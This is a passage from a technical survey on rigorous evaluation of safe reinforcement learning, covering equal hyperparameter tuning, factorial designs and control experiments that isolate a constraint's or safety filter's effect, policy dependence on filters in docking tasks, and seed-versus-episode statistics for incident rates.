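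Earlier work raised similar complaints about reinforcement learning in general. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) showed that hyperparameters, network sizes, seeds and code bases could substantially change an algorithm's results. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of PPO's advantage in reward over TRPO to code details such as reward scaling, rather than to PPO's clipped objective. In safe reinforcement learning, a new constraint often comes with new code too, so the code may explain some of the improvement credited to the constraint.

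### How much tuning can achieve without a constraint

Suppose a researcher trains 20 configurations of a driving agent. Their measured collision rates have a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and are roughly normally distributed. On average, the lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected rate of the best configuration is

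$$8\%-1.87\times2\%\approx4.3\% .$$

This is 47% below the mean, even though the agent had no constraint. If the 20 configurations had belonged to an agent with an ineffective constraint, and the baseline had been a single typical configuration, the paper would have reported a 47% reduction in collisions.

| Configurations tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lowest collision rate | 8.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 3.5% |

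The first few configurations tried during tuning matter most. If the baseline gets 5 configurations and the constrained agent gets 20, the unequal tuning alone produces an apparent 25% reduction in incidents. If both get 20, this false reduction is zero on average.

Part of the fall from 8% to 4.3% may be luck. Configurations differ in their true collision rates, but their measured rates also vary with the seeds and the test episodes. Let ρ be the share of the variance that comes from true differences. If both sources of variation are normal, the expected true rate of the chosen configuration is

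$$8\%-\rho\times3.7\% .$$

If ρ is 0.5, the true rate is about 6.1%. Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds would reveal this rate and so remove the half of the reduction that was due to luck. The other half would remain, because the configuration really is better than average. Only a search of the same size for the baseline would show that the constraint did not cause that half.

### Identical settings or equal tuning

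Researchers use two different standards of fairness. One gives every method identical hyperparameters. The other gives every method an equal chance to find good ones. In the notation of the causal claim, where $R$ is the incident rate averaged over seeds, they measure different things:

$$\Delta_{\text{same}}=R(\text{on},h)-R(\text{off},h),\qquad \Delta_{\text{tuned}}=R(\text{on},h_{\text{on}})-R(\text{off},h_{\text{off}}).$$

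Here *h* is a shared configuration, while $h_{\text{on}}$ and $h_{\text{off}}$ are the configurations that equally large searches find for the constrained agent and the baseline.

Using the same settings *h* for both agents isolates the constraint's effect at *h* and stops researchers from favouring their own method by tuning it harder. This works well if *h* suits both agents, but if it suits only one, the comparison is a poor guide to how the methods would perform in practice, even though it is controlled.

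CRAX uses one shared configuration for its PPO-based methods, and its sweeps show how much a shared value can affect the results. The table gives the reward on the easiest level of Point Push at two values of the entropy coefficient (the bonus for acting randomly). Cost stayed between 24.2 and 25.7 in every case.

| Entropy coefficient | PPO with a multiplier | PPO with PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
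| 0.005 (default) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

Each row compares the methods at identical settings. FOCOPS is well ahead in the first row and well behind in the second, and lowering PPO's clip parameter reverses the order in the same way. The exact figures are uncertain because each configuration has three seeds, but the reversal is large. A reader could not tell from either row alone which method to use.

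One reason to tune agents equally is that settings that suit one may handicap another. Another is that anyone who deploys an agent will tune it first and want to know how it performs afterward.

If both methods get the same number of tuning runs, the result depends on how well those runs cover each method's hyperparameters. A constrained method usually has more hyperparameters, so the runs cover a smaller share of its possible configurations. With three values for each of four shared hyperparameters, a full grid has 81 configurations. Adding two more hyperparameters raises that to 729. Searching both grids completely would give the constrained method nine times the tuning budget, while an equal budget would leave most of its grid untested. The equal budget is still fairer for a practical comparison, because anyone who uses the method also has to tune the extra hyperparameters.

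If equal tuning selects different learning rates for the two agents, the difference in incidents reflects the combined effect of adding the constraint and retuning. To find the effect of the constraint alone, the researcher can also run each agent at the settings chosen for the other. If the constraint reduces incidents at both $h_{\text{on}}$ and $h_{\text{off}}$, the conclusion depends little on which comparison is used.

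Many papers meet neither standard exactly. Hamilton and colleagues used established hyperparameters for each algorithm and environment to limit the impact of tuning. Borrowing settings takes little compute and prevents researchers from favouring their own method. However, settings originally chosen for agents without a filter may favour the baseline.

Wagner and colleagues kept the default settings of a software library for their ten baselines but set the cost limit to 0. The makers of that library had used a limit of 25 in their own comparisons. The change matters most for methods with a multiplier, because the usual update becomes

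$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda\hat C_k .$$

With a cost limit of zero, the multiplier can never fall, because cost is never negative. If the mean episode cost is 10 and the multiplier learning rate is 0.01, each update adds 0.1. After 50 updates the multiplier has risen by 5, and it stays there even if the agent never has another incident. With a limit of 25, the same costs would have lowered the multiplier toward zero.

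Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a limit of 0 makes these methods highly sensitive to the multiplier's starting value, but they kept the default of 0.001. For their own method, they tried values from 0.6 to 0.9 for its one new hyperparameter, the safety bias, and used 0.75 on every task.

That search probably gave SB-TRPO only a small advantage. Changing the safety bias mostly traded reward for safety along a nearly straight line, and the baselines' results were usually worse than those on the line. The baselines were also rerun with a limit of 15. This made them less safe without much more reward on the easier tasks, and clearly less safe with modestly more reward on the harder ones. So the strict limit alone doesn't explain the baselines' poor results. They might still have done better at a limit of 0 with settings chosen for it.

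The settings also differed in how many rounds of approximation the methods used to calculate the direction of each update. SB-TRPO used 50, while the TRPO-based baselines used 15. The extra rounds may have had no effect on incidents, but running a baseline with 50 rounds would have shown whether they mattered.

### A procedure for tuning

Before training, the researcher should write down which hyperparameters to search and over what ranges. Shared hyperparameters, such as the policy learning rate, should have the same range for every method. Penalty weights need a range spanning several orders of magnitude, because the right weight depends on the units of reward and cost.

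If a hyperparameter's best value is at either end of the range searched, a better one may lie beyond it. The researcher should then extend the range for all the methods, not just the one that seems to need it. In CRAX's sweep on Point Push, PPO with a multiplier had its best value at the end of the range for four of the five shared hyperparameters: the learning rate, entropy coefficient, discount factor and clip parameter.

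Each method should get the same number of tuning runs and the same number of steps per run. A search over 20 configurations with three seeds each takes 60 runs. Tomilin and colleagues report 13 minutes for a PPO run on their robot-arm task, so the search would take 13 hours per method. A slower simulator may leave time only for a smaller search, but that search can still be the same size for every method.

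Failed runs and preliminary experiments count toward the budget too. This is hard to enforce because researchers often adjust a new method informally during development and keep no record. Choosing the limits can also take work. Milosevic and colleagues calibrated theirs separately for each simulated body before training, and they acknowledge that their method still needs tuning. A partial remedy is to finish developing the method and then tune every agent from scratch on tasks that were not used to develop it.

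The researcher also needs a rule for choosing among the configurations. A sensible rule is to choose the one with the highest reward among those whose cost is within the limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none qualifies. Applying this rule to an unconstrained baseline needs care, as an example with three invented baseline configurations and one constrained agent shows.

| Agent | Reward | Cost |
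|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 100 | 60 |
| Baseline B | 92 | 30 |
| Baseline C | 60 | 24 |
| Constrained | 90 | 24 |

If the researcher picks the baseline by reward alone, they choose A, and the constraint appears to cut cost by 60% and reward by 10%. Under the rule above with a limit of 25, they choose C, and the constraint appears to raise reward by 50% without changing cost. Both comparisons are worth reporting because the first shows what happens when designers ignore safety, and the second shows whether careful tuning could have replaced the constraint. B is also informative because it gets most of the reduction in cost with a slightly higher reward than the constrained agent.

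A strict cost limit can make the choice of hyperparameters arbitrary. On Point Push, PPO with a multiplier achieved a reward of 74.7 at a cost of 25.1 with a clip parameter of 0.2, and a reward of 70.1 at a cost of 25.0 with the higher entropy coefficient. A limit of 25 rejects the first setting and accepts the second, although three seeds can't distinguish costs that differ by 0.1. A small tolerance, fixed in advance and identical for every method, makes the choice less dependent on noise.

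Using the same selection rule for every method can still help one more than another. In their walking experiments, Milosevic and colleagues measured gait every 200,000 steps for 100 million steps. For each method, they reported the measurement with the best average score over three seeds, out of about 500. This rule may have favored the older method, because its score fluctuated more during training and so had higher peaks. The best scores of the two methods were within 2 percentage points of each other on all three bodies.

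After choosing a configuration, the researcher should retrain it with seeds that the search did not use and report only those runs, even if they put the agent slightly over the cost limit. For example, the search might use three seeds for each of 20 configurations, and the final comparison might use ten new seeds for the chosen configuration.

Finally, a paper can report how performance depends on the amount of tuning. This needs no extra training if the researcher has kept the results of the search. Sort the rewards of the *n* configurations from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(n)}$. If someone had tried only *k* of them, chosen at random, the expected best reward would be

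$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}x_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The fraction is the probability that the configuration ranked *i* is the best of the *k*. CRAX's sweep of shared hyperparameters on Point Push has 11 configurations of PPO with a multiplier and 9 of FOCOPS. All had costs between 24.2 and 26.4, so all 20 count as eligible in the calculation. Applying the formula to this sweep gives the following expected rewards.

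| Configurations tried | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 37 | 53 | 69 | 79 |
| FOCOPS | 46 | 50 | 51 | 53 |

FOCOPS is the better choice for someone who can try only one configuration, while PPO with a multiplier is better for anyone who can try two or more. The point at which PPO overtakes FOCOPS depends on which configurations the sweep included. This sweep changed one hyperparameter at a time and left out FOCOPS's coefficient for limiting policy changes, which is influential. The figures for larger searches are also somewhat optimistic, because the same three seeds were used to rank the configurations and to score them.

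## Isolating the effect of the constraint

Suppose a paper reports that an unconstrained driving agent had 12 collisions per 100 episodes and a constrained agent had 5, but the constrained agent also had new training settings, including a different learning rate. Training an unconstrained agent with the new settings and a constrained agent with the old ones would show whether the reduction came from the constraint, the settings, or both.

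| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 12 | 6 |
| Constrained | 10 | 5 |

The constraint reduces collisions by 2 with the old settings and by 1 with the new settings. It therefore accounts for only 1 or 2 of the 7-collision difference between the two published agents. The new settings account for the other 5 or 6.

### Main effects and interaction

A factorial design is an experiment that includes every combination of the factors under study, which here are the constraint and the settings. The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the values of the other factor:

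$$\text{constraint}=\frac{(12-10)+(6-5)}{2}=1.5,\qquad \text{settings}=\frac{(12-6)+(10-5)}{2}=5.5 .$$

The two main effects add up to the full difference of 7.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Here the constraint removes one more collision with the old settings than with the new ones, but it removes a sixth of the collisions in both cases. An interaction can therefore appear when the effect is measured as a difference but not when it is measured as a ratio, so a paper should report all four rates.

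Real interactions can be much larger. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained small simulated robots to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or each other. A run-time filter corrected unsafe actions during training but was removed for the final test. The researchers varied distillation, which teaches the policy to copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision situations, and the learning algorithm, which was either SAC or implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL learns only from actions that the robots actually carried out. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, from three seeds with 100 episodes each.

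| Test | Distillation | SAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots | No | 98.3% | 8.0% |
| Three robots | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Sixteen robots | No | 100% | 100% |
| Sixteen robots | Yes | 13% | 7% |

With three robots, distillation reduced SAC's collision rate by 98.3 percentage points but IQL's by only 8. The main effect, which averages these to 53 points, describes neither algorithm. A test that is too easy or too hard can create or hide an interaction. The interaction here arose partly because distillation reduced both rates to zero and they could fall no further. When the same policies controlled sixteen robots, distillation reduced the rate by 87 points with SAC and 93 with IQL, so the interaction was small and in the opposite direction.

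### When the full grid is too expensive

Each additional factor doubles the number of combinations to test. If the constrained agent differs from the baseline in its constraint, learning rate, training length and network size, there are 16 combinations, or 160 runs with ten seeds per combination.

The most useful single addition is an unconstrained agent with all the new settings. It takes ten more runs and gives the constraint's effect at the settings the paper used. In the example above, that effect is 1 collision. Adding a constrained agent with all the old settings completes a two-by-two grid that treats the settings as one bundle. The grid is enough unless someone needs to know which of the new settings helped.

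A researcher can estimate each factor's effect separately by running half of the grid, for example the eight combinations in which an even number of the four factors have their new values. The two published agents are among these (with zero and four new values), so only six more need to be trained. Each factor has its new value in four of the eight combinations. The researcher can't separate the constraint's main effect from a joint effect that appears only when the other three factors combine, and has to assume that this joint effect is small. The researcher also can't tell some of the two-way interactions apart.

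In a two-by-two grid with equal noise in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many seeds.

### Identical conditions

A factorial comparison isolates the constraint's effect only if nothing else differs, and it doesn't show how the constraint reduced incidents. Five controls address these problems.

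| Control | Explanation that it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Same environments, start states and termination rules | The baseline had a harder task | Published precedents |
| Constraint code running, with a limit too high to bind | The extra code changed the agent | Precedent for filters, proposal for multipliers |
| Several cost limits | Something other than the limit set the cost | Published precedents |
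| Equal task success | The agent did less of its task | Proposal, though many papers report both outcomes |
| Random interventions at the same frequency | Any interruption would have helped | Proposal |

In one task, Hamilton and colleagues required agents to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. With or without a filter, every agent started within 0.8 radians, and its episode ended if the pendulum passed 1 radian. (The agents also need matching training budgets.)

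A closer match is possible when a researcher adds a filter to an already trained policy. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested robot arms controlled by large pretrained models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The filter simulated each movement before the arm made it. If the filter predicted a safety violation, such as knocking over another object, it looked for a safer movement.

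Bolla ran each episode twice, once with the filter and once without, using the same task, object layout and random noise. Of 200 episodes on the LIBERO-10 task set, the filter turned 50 from unsafe to safe and 3 from safe to unsafe. Unpaired episodes would have shown only the net gain of 23.5 percentage points in the share of safe episodes.

Two runs with the same layout and noise can still differ. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the first decision was the same in only 107 of 150 pairs, and Bolla calculated the filter's effect from those 107.

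### A limit that cannot bind

A constrained agent has extra parts, such as a network that predicts cost. These parts, or a mistake in their code, might change the agent's behaviour even when the cost limit has no influence. To test this, a researcher can keep all the parts running but set the limit so high that it never binds. If cost is at most 1 per step and episodes last 1,000 steps, a limit of 1,000 is high enough. If the multiplier starts at zero, it will stay there, and the agent should have the same average incident rate as the ordinary baseline. If its rate is lower, something other than the limit is responsible.

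Setting the limit just above the baseline's final cost isn't enough, because cost may have exceeded the limit earlier in training and raised the multiplier.

Two tasks in CRAX happen to provide an imperfect version of this control. Plain PPO already stayed within the limit of 25 on the easiest levels of Humanoid Height (the low-ceiling task) and Walker Pathway (where a two-legged robot has to avoid stepping in hazard zones). Tomilin and colleagues report the following final results.

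| Method | Height reward | Height cost | Pathway reward | Pathway cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 5,230 | 20.2 | 8,262 | 15.0 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2,793 | 6.4 | 8,974 | 16.6 |
| PPO with PID | 3,717 | 7.6 | 4,633 | 12.6 |
| P3O | 2,329 | 6.9 | 9,137 | 16.2 |
| FOCOPS | 2,564 | 6.4 | 877 | 6.2 |

Since PPO met the limit without a constraint, the limit cannot explain any reduction in cost on these tasks. On Walker Pathway, PPO with a multiplier and P3O had about the same cost and reward as plain PPO, as expected. FOCOPS had 59% less cost, but it barely learned to walk. Its penalty weight starts at 0.1, so the penalty may have discouraged the robot from walking before the limit had any effect, or the FOCOPS update rule may suit the task badly. On Humanoid Height, the puzzling drop in cost noted earlier for PPO with a multiplier also occurred with the other three constrained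 methods, which had at least 62% less cost than plain PPO.

The fixed-penalty agent is an exception because its penalty doesn't depend on a limit, so its lower costs (15.0 on Humanoid Height and 7.8 on Walker Pathway) could be real effects. The equivalent control for a penalty is to set its weight to zero.

The limit on Humanoid Height does bind for SAC, so a multiplier could have a real effect on a SAC agent there.

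To isolate the effect of a run-time filter, a researcher can compare it with an inactive copy that makes all the same calculations but never changes an action. Bolla made this comparison on RoboCasa. Both versions repeatedly save and restore the simulator's state, so any side effects of doing so can't explain a difference between them. The active filter raised the share of safe episodes by 30.8 percentage points, with most of the gain on one of the three tasks.

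### Several cost limits

If the limit controls cost, cost should rise and fall with the limit. If the constrained agent was safer only because of a better learning rate, changing the limit should have little effect on cost.

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO with a multiplier at limits of 15, 25 and 35. They report that the agent reliably adapted to the limit in every environment. Reward fell substantially more when they lowered the limit from 25 to 15 than it rose when they raised it to 35. This is good evidence that the multiplier controls cost where the limit binds. The two tasks above add little to this evidence because plain PPO's final cost on them is already below 25, so limits of 25 and 35 should produce much the same agent.

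Measuring how much the constraint lowered cost requires an unconstrained baseline, even when cost follows the limit. For example, if an unconstrained agent with the new settings would have a cost of 27, constrained agents could match limits of 15 and 25 exactly, but the limit of 25 would have lowered cost by only 2.

The limits also have to leave the agent room to do its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tests a cost limit of 20 on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. PPO with a multiplier kept its cost between 18.5 and 20.8 on all of them, but every method's returns fell to near zero on the pushing and button-pressing tasks. The researchers therefore prefer a separate limit for each task, neither too loose nor too tight. Choosing these limits before seeing the constrained agent's results prevents a researcher from picking whichever limit makes the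 constraint look best.

Some policies can be tested at several limits without retraining. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the policy receives a safety budget along with its observation. If the agent has incurred cost *c* by step *t* of an *H*-step episode, and the limit for the whole episode is $\delta_0$, the budget it receives is

$$\delta_t=\frac{\delta_0-c}{H-t}\times\frac{1-\gamma^{H-t}}{1-\gamma}.$$

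The first fraction spreads the remaining allowance evenly over the remaining steps, and the second converts the result into a discounted sum. The paper includes an evaluation at three limits. When a single trained policy handles every limit, differences in training can't explain changes in its incident rate from one limit to another.

### Equal task success

In Gadipudi and colleagues' test with three robots and four obstacles, the agent trained with SAC and no distillation reached every goal but collided in 98.3% of episodes. With extra reward terms that penalise getting too close to anything and triggering the filter, the collision rate fell to 44.0%, but only 11.4% of robots reached their goals. The two agents differ only in their reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra terms well. But much of the reduction in collisions may have come from robots that never completed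 the crossing.

To compare agents at equal success, a researcher can train baselines with several penalty weights. Suppose the constrained agent finishes 80% of its trips with 5 collisions per 100 episodes. One baseline finishes 90% with 12 collisions, and another with a larger penalty finishes 70% with 6. An agent that chose between these two baselines by coin toss before each episode would, on average, finish 80% of its trips with 9 collisions. The constrained agent therefore has 4 fewer collisions per 100 episodes than an equally successful baseline.

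This comparison tests whether the constraint improves safety at a given success rate. It doesn't measure the constraint's total effect, because giving up some trips may be one way the constraint works. The researcher should match the agents' overall success rates rather than simply discard failed episodes, because the constraint may change which episodes fail. The remaining episodes might then differ in difficulty between the two agents.

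Most papers report success rates alongside safety without comparing agents at equal success rates, but these results can still be informative. With Bolla's filter, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 percentage points. The gain in safety therefore came mostly from episodes in which the robot also completed its task.

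### Random interventions

A run-time filter might reduce incidents just by interrupting the agent. For example, if the filter makes a car brake, braking at random moments might also prevent collisions because the car covers less ground. To test this, the researcher can record how often the filter intervenes and for how long, then apply the same replacement action at random moments, just as often and for just as long. If the real filter prevents 7 collisions per 100 episodes and random braking prevents 5, the timing of the filter's interventions accounts for only 2.

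Random interventions can also cause collisions, for example by stopping a car in fast traffic. The comparison therefore has to include the unfiltered agent. Otherwise a useless filter could appear effective just because random braking causes more collisions.

Bolla tested the filter's parts separately. When the filter predicts a violation, it simulates 15 alternative movements and ranks them by their predicted violations. If none is safe, it also tries two short fallback motions that lift the arm. On LIBERO-10, ranking without the fallbacks gave a safety gain 9.5 percentage points smaller than the full filter's. Using the fallbacks without ranking gave a gain only 3.5 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore required only predicting danger and lifting the arm. Bolla did not try random interventions. The filter changed the movement at just 4.9%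 of decisions, so lifting the arm at random equally often would be an easy way to test how much the prediction matters.

Filters often come with a penalty, which also needs to be tested separately. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the filter and its penalty together. Control became substantially worse on two of three tasks, but the result can't show whether this came from removing the filter or the penalty.

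### The 880-agent experiment

Hamilton and colleagues varied the filter and the penalty separately. Besides the pendulum, they used a task in which one spacecraft docks with another, in two or three dimensions. The agent succeeds if it comes within 20 metres of the other spacecraft at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and it must obey a speed limit that decreases as it approaches. They trained PPO and SAC agents in five configurations.

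| Configuration | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Baseline | No filter or punishment |
| Punished baseline | The agent loses reward when it breaks a safety rule |
| Filter | The filter replaces unsafe actions |
| Filter with punishment | The agent also loses reward when the filter intervenes |
| Corrected action | The agent learns from the filter's action as if it were its own |

The docking experiments also compared four filters. Each filter either switched to a backup controller or made the smallest safe change to the agent's action. It recognised danger either by using a safe region defined in advance or by simulating whether the backup controller could still recover. This gives 40 combinations of algorithm, configuration and filter for each of the two docking tasks. The pendulum task had one filter and no punished baseline, which adds 8. Training each of the 88 combinations with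 ten seeds produced 880 agents.

The researchers tested each finished agent in 100 episodes, with the filter on and with it off. The table shows the PPO results for the filter that simulates recovery and switches to a backup controller. The violation columns give the average number of steps that broke a safety rule, divided by the average episode length, with the filter off.

| Configuration | 2D success, on | 2D success, off | 2D violations | 3D success, on | 3D success, off | 3D violations |
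|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.73 | 0.27 | 45% | 0.35 | 0.27 | 44% |
| Punished baseline | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.1% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.1% |
| Filter | 0.92 | 0.34 | 84% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 71% |
| Filter with punishment | 0.73 | 0.46 | 36% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.2% |
| Corrected action | 0.02 | 0.00 | 68% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 100% |

In 2D docking, the agent trained with the filter and no punishment succeeded in 92% of episodes with the filter on but only 34% with it off. It had become dependent on the filter, which intervened at 28% of steps. In 3D docking, the agent trained with the filter and punishment succeeded in 89% of episodes with the filter on and 92% with it off. The filter intervened only once in 1,000 episodes.

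Punishment doesn't always prevent dependence on the filter. In 2D docking, the punished agent's success rate fell from 0.73 with one filter to 0.46 without it. With a filter that used a predefined safe region and the same kind of backup controller, the corresponding rates were 0.88 and 0.89. Dependence also varied between seeds, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent and that training with a filter always carries this risk.

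An agent's success rate can hide its dependence on a safety filter. In 2D docking, one filter used a predefined safe region and made the smallest change that kept the agent's action safe. Removing this filter lowered the punished agent's success rate only from 0.93 to 0.80, but the agent then broke the safety rules at 39% of its steps.

The number of violations per episode can also be misleading when episodes differ in length. In 3D docking, the corrected-action agent had 15 unsafe steps per episode without the filter, compared with 149 for the baseline. Its count was 90% lower because its episodes lasted only 15 steps, all of them unsafe.

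The pendulum task was easier. PPO agents trained with the filter, with or without punishment, kept the pendulum upright for the full 200 steps when tested without the filter, as did the baseline. Only the corrected-action agent failed, lasting 65 steps on average. SAC also did well on the pendulum but rarely learned to dock, with success usually below 0.06, so its docking results are weak evidence about whether a capable agent would come to depend on the filter.

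### A safe agent, or a safe agent plus a filter

The baseline and filter rows of the table form another two-by-two grid, with the filter on or off in training and on or off in testing. In 2D docking, turning the filter on during testing raised success by about 0.5 for the agent trained without it and 0.6 for the agent trained with it. Training with the filter raised success by about 0.2 if the filter stayed on during testing, and by less than 0.1 if it was turned off. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the filter on during testing rather than from what the policy had learned.

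Gadipudi and colleagues explain why a policy may fail to learn safety from a filter. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected action, and the algorithm overvalues those proposals because the corrected action has a good outcome. The filter also keeps the agent away from near-collisions, so the agent gets little experience in avoiding them.

A policy's dependence on the filter may not matter if the filter will always be present. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to satisfy the safety constraints itself. In a *FAITH* (2026) experiment, return fell when the researchers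 stopped training the policy through the filter, because the policy no longer adapted to the interventions.

Evaluators need to test the agent with the filter on to support a claim about the whole system, and with it off to support a claim that the policy itself became safer. Both results matter if the filter might fail in use.

The punished baseline, which trained without a filter, broke the safety rules at only about 0.1% of steps in both docking tasks. Hamilton and colleagues found that it was consistently among the best configurations when tested without a filter. But it could break the rules during training, so they recommend using the filter with punishment when training itself has to be safe.

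### One set of hyperparameters

Hamilton and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed across configurations, so the effects they measured belong to those settings.

The constraint's effect on the corrected-action agents is hard to isolate. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that these PPO agents failed because the filter's interventions stopped them from exploring, but the training settings may also have contributed. PPO's updates depend on how likely the policy was to choose each action, and the filter may have substituted actions the policy was very unlikely to choose, which can make learning unstable. The policy learning rate for docking was 0.001344, more than four times the rate for the pendulum. A lower rate might have helped, but an experiment with one learning rate can't show whether it would.

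Fixed settings also weaken the comparison between algorithms. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a filter. But the designers of the docking tasks chose the reward values with PPO in mind, and Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that this may help explain why SAC struggled. Repeating the main configurations at a second learning rate, and with rewards that suit SAC, would show how widely the conclusions hold.

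Results varied considerably even at fixed settings. The researchers trained a new set of punished baselines for each of the four filters, although these agents never used a filter in training. In 2D docking without a filter, the four sets of PPO agents had success rates of 0.68, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.93. Groups of ten seeds can therefore differ by about 0.24 without any intended difference in training. The fall from 0.92 to 0.34 is much larger, and both rates come from the same agents, tested with and without the filter. The difference in 3D docking between the punished baseline (0.79) and the agent trained with a filter and punishment (0.92) is small enough to be chance.

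## Seeds, episodes and the uncertainty of a difference

Two agents that differ only in a safety constraint can have different incident rates by chance, because both training and testing involve randomness. Training the same configuration with a new seed produces a different policy, which may be safer or more dangerous. Testing the same policy on new episodes can also produce a different number of incidents. Running more test episodes reduces the variation from testing but not from training.

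Suppose a researcher trains *n* seeds and tests each policy on *m* episodes. Let *p* be the average probability of an incident per episode, and $\sigma_b$ the standard deviation of the policies' true probabilities. The variance of the measured average rate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}.$$

Extra test episodes shrink the second term, but only extra seeds shrink the first.

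### Pooling episodes

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher trains a baseline agent and a constrained agent with ten seeds each and tests every policy on 1,000 episodes. The baseline policies collide in 2.0% of episodes on average, and the constrained policies in 1.2%.

One way to analyse this is to pool the episodes, which gives 200 collisions in 10,000 episodes against 120 in 10,000. The overall rate is 1.6%, so if the agents were equally safe, the standard error of the difference (its standard deviation over repeated experiments) would be

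$$\sqrt{0.016\times0.984\times\Big(\frac1{10{,}000}+\frac1{10{,}000}\Big)}=0.00177 .$$

The observed difference of 0.008 is about 4.5 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in fewer than 1 in 100,000 experiments.

But suppose the ten collision rates within each arm have a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. If each seed counts as one observation, the standard error of the difference is $1.2\sqrt{1/10+1/10}=0.54$ points. For two groups of ten, a 95% interval extends 2.10 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the reduction is 0.8 ± 1.1 points, or roughly −0.3 to 1.9. The data are compatible with a constraint that removes nearly all collisions and with one that slightly increases them.

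Pooling episodes understates the noise because the 1,000 episodes from one policy all reflect that policy's behavior. More generally, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) note in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a simple binomial model understates the noise in test results when errors are correlated. Here, each arm's 10,000 episodes provide only about as much information as 1,100 episodes that each came from a newly trained policy.

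The pooled analysis can show whether these ten constrained policies collide less on average than these ten baseline policies, which may matter to someone who plans to deploy exactly those policies. It provides little evidence about what the next training run will produce.

The policies' measured rates have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and chance in the test episodes alone would produce one of about 0.4 points. Because variances add, the policies' true rates have a standard deviation of about 1.13 points. The table uses that figure to show what other designs would give if the average rates stayed the same.

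| Design, per arm | Analysis | 95% interval for the reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds × 1,000 episodes | Pooled episodes | 0.45 to 1.15 |
| 10 seeds × 1,000 episodes | By seed | −0.33 to 1.93 |
| 10 seeds × 10,000 episodes | By seed | −0.27 to 1.87 |
| 40 seeds × 250 episodes | By seed | 0.18 to 1.42 |

Ten times as much testing barely changes the interval. Spreading the original 10,000 episodes over 40 seeds narrows it enough to exclude zero.

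### Intervals for one policy

If each episode either has an incident or doesn't, and episodes are independent, the number of episodes with an incident follows a binomial distribution. For a measured rate $\hat p$ over *m* episodes, the Wilson interval works well even at low rates:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2m}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m}+\frac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{m}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

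Twelve collisions in 1,000 episodes give an interval from 0.7% to 2.1%.

When an episode can contain several incidents, or exposure is a distance or a time, the usual model is a Poisson distribution. It assumes that incidents occur independently and at a constant rate. For *K* incidents over exposure *T*, the exact 95% interval for the rate is

$$\frac{\chi^2_{0.025,\,2K}}{2T}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{\chi^2_{0.975,\,2K+2}}{2T},$$

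where $\chi^2_{q,\nu}$ is the *q* quantile of a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The lower end is zero when *K* is zero. Twelve collisions in 500 km give 0.012 to 0.042 per kilometre. If a robot bumps the same wall repeatedly, the incidents are not independent and the interval is too narrow. A warning sign is a variance between equal-length episodes well above the mean count.

A policy with no incidents still has an uncertain rate. The largest rate that would produce *m* clean episodes at least 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^m=0.05$, which gives the rule of three:

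$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{m}\approx\frac3m .$$

If no collision occurs in 1,000 episodes, the upper bound on the collision rate is near 0.3%. Tomilin and colleagues averaged CRAX's final results over 128 episodes, which is plenty for estimating a mean cost near 25. However, 128 episodes without a collision would leave an upper bound of 2.3% on the collision rate.

The rule also applies to seeds. If ten training runs all produce policies that hardly ever crash, up to 26% of runs could still produce a policy that crashes often, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05. Testing the same ten policies for more episodes does not lower that bound.

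### Comparing two training procedures

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different spreads. With mean rates $r_0$ and $r_1$ and standard deviations between seeds $s_0$ and $s_1$, it uses

$$t=\frac{r_0-r_1}{\sqrt{s_0^2/n_0+s_1^2/n_1}} .$$

The same standard error gives a confidence interval for the difference. In the collision example, *t* is 1.5, below the 2.10 needed for significance. The test assumes that results are roughly bell-shaped, which is doubtful when most policies have rates near zero and a few crash often.

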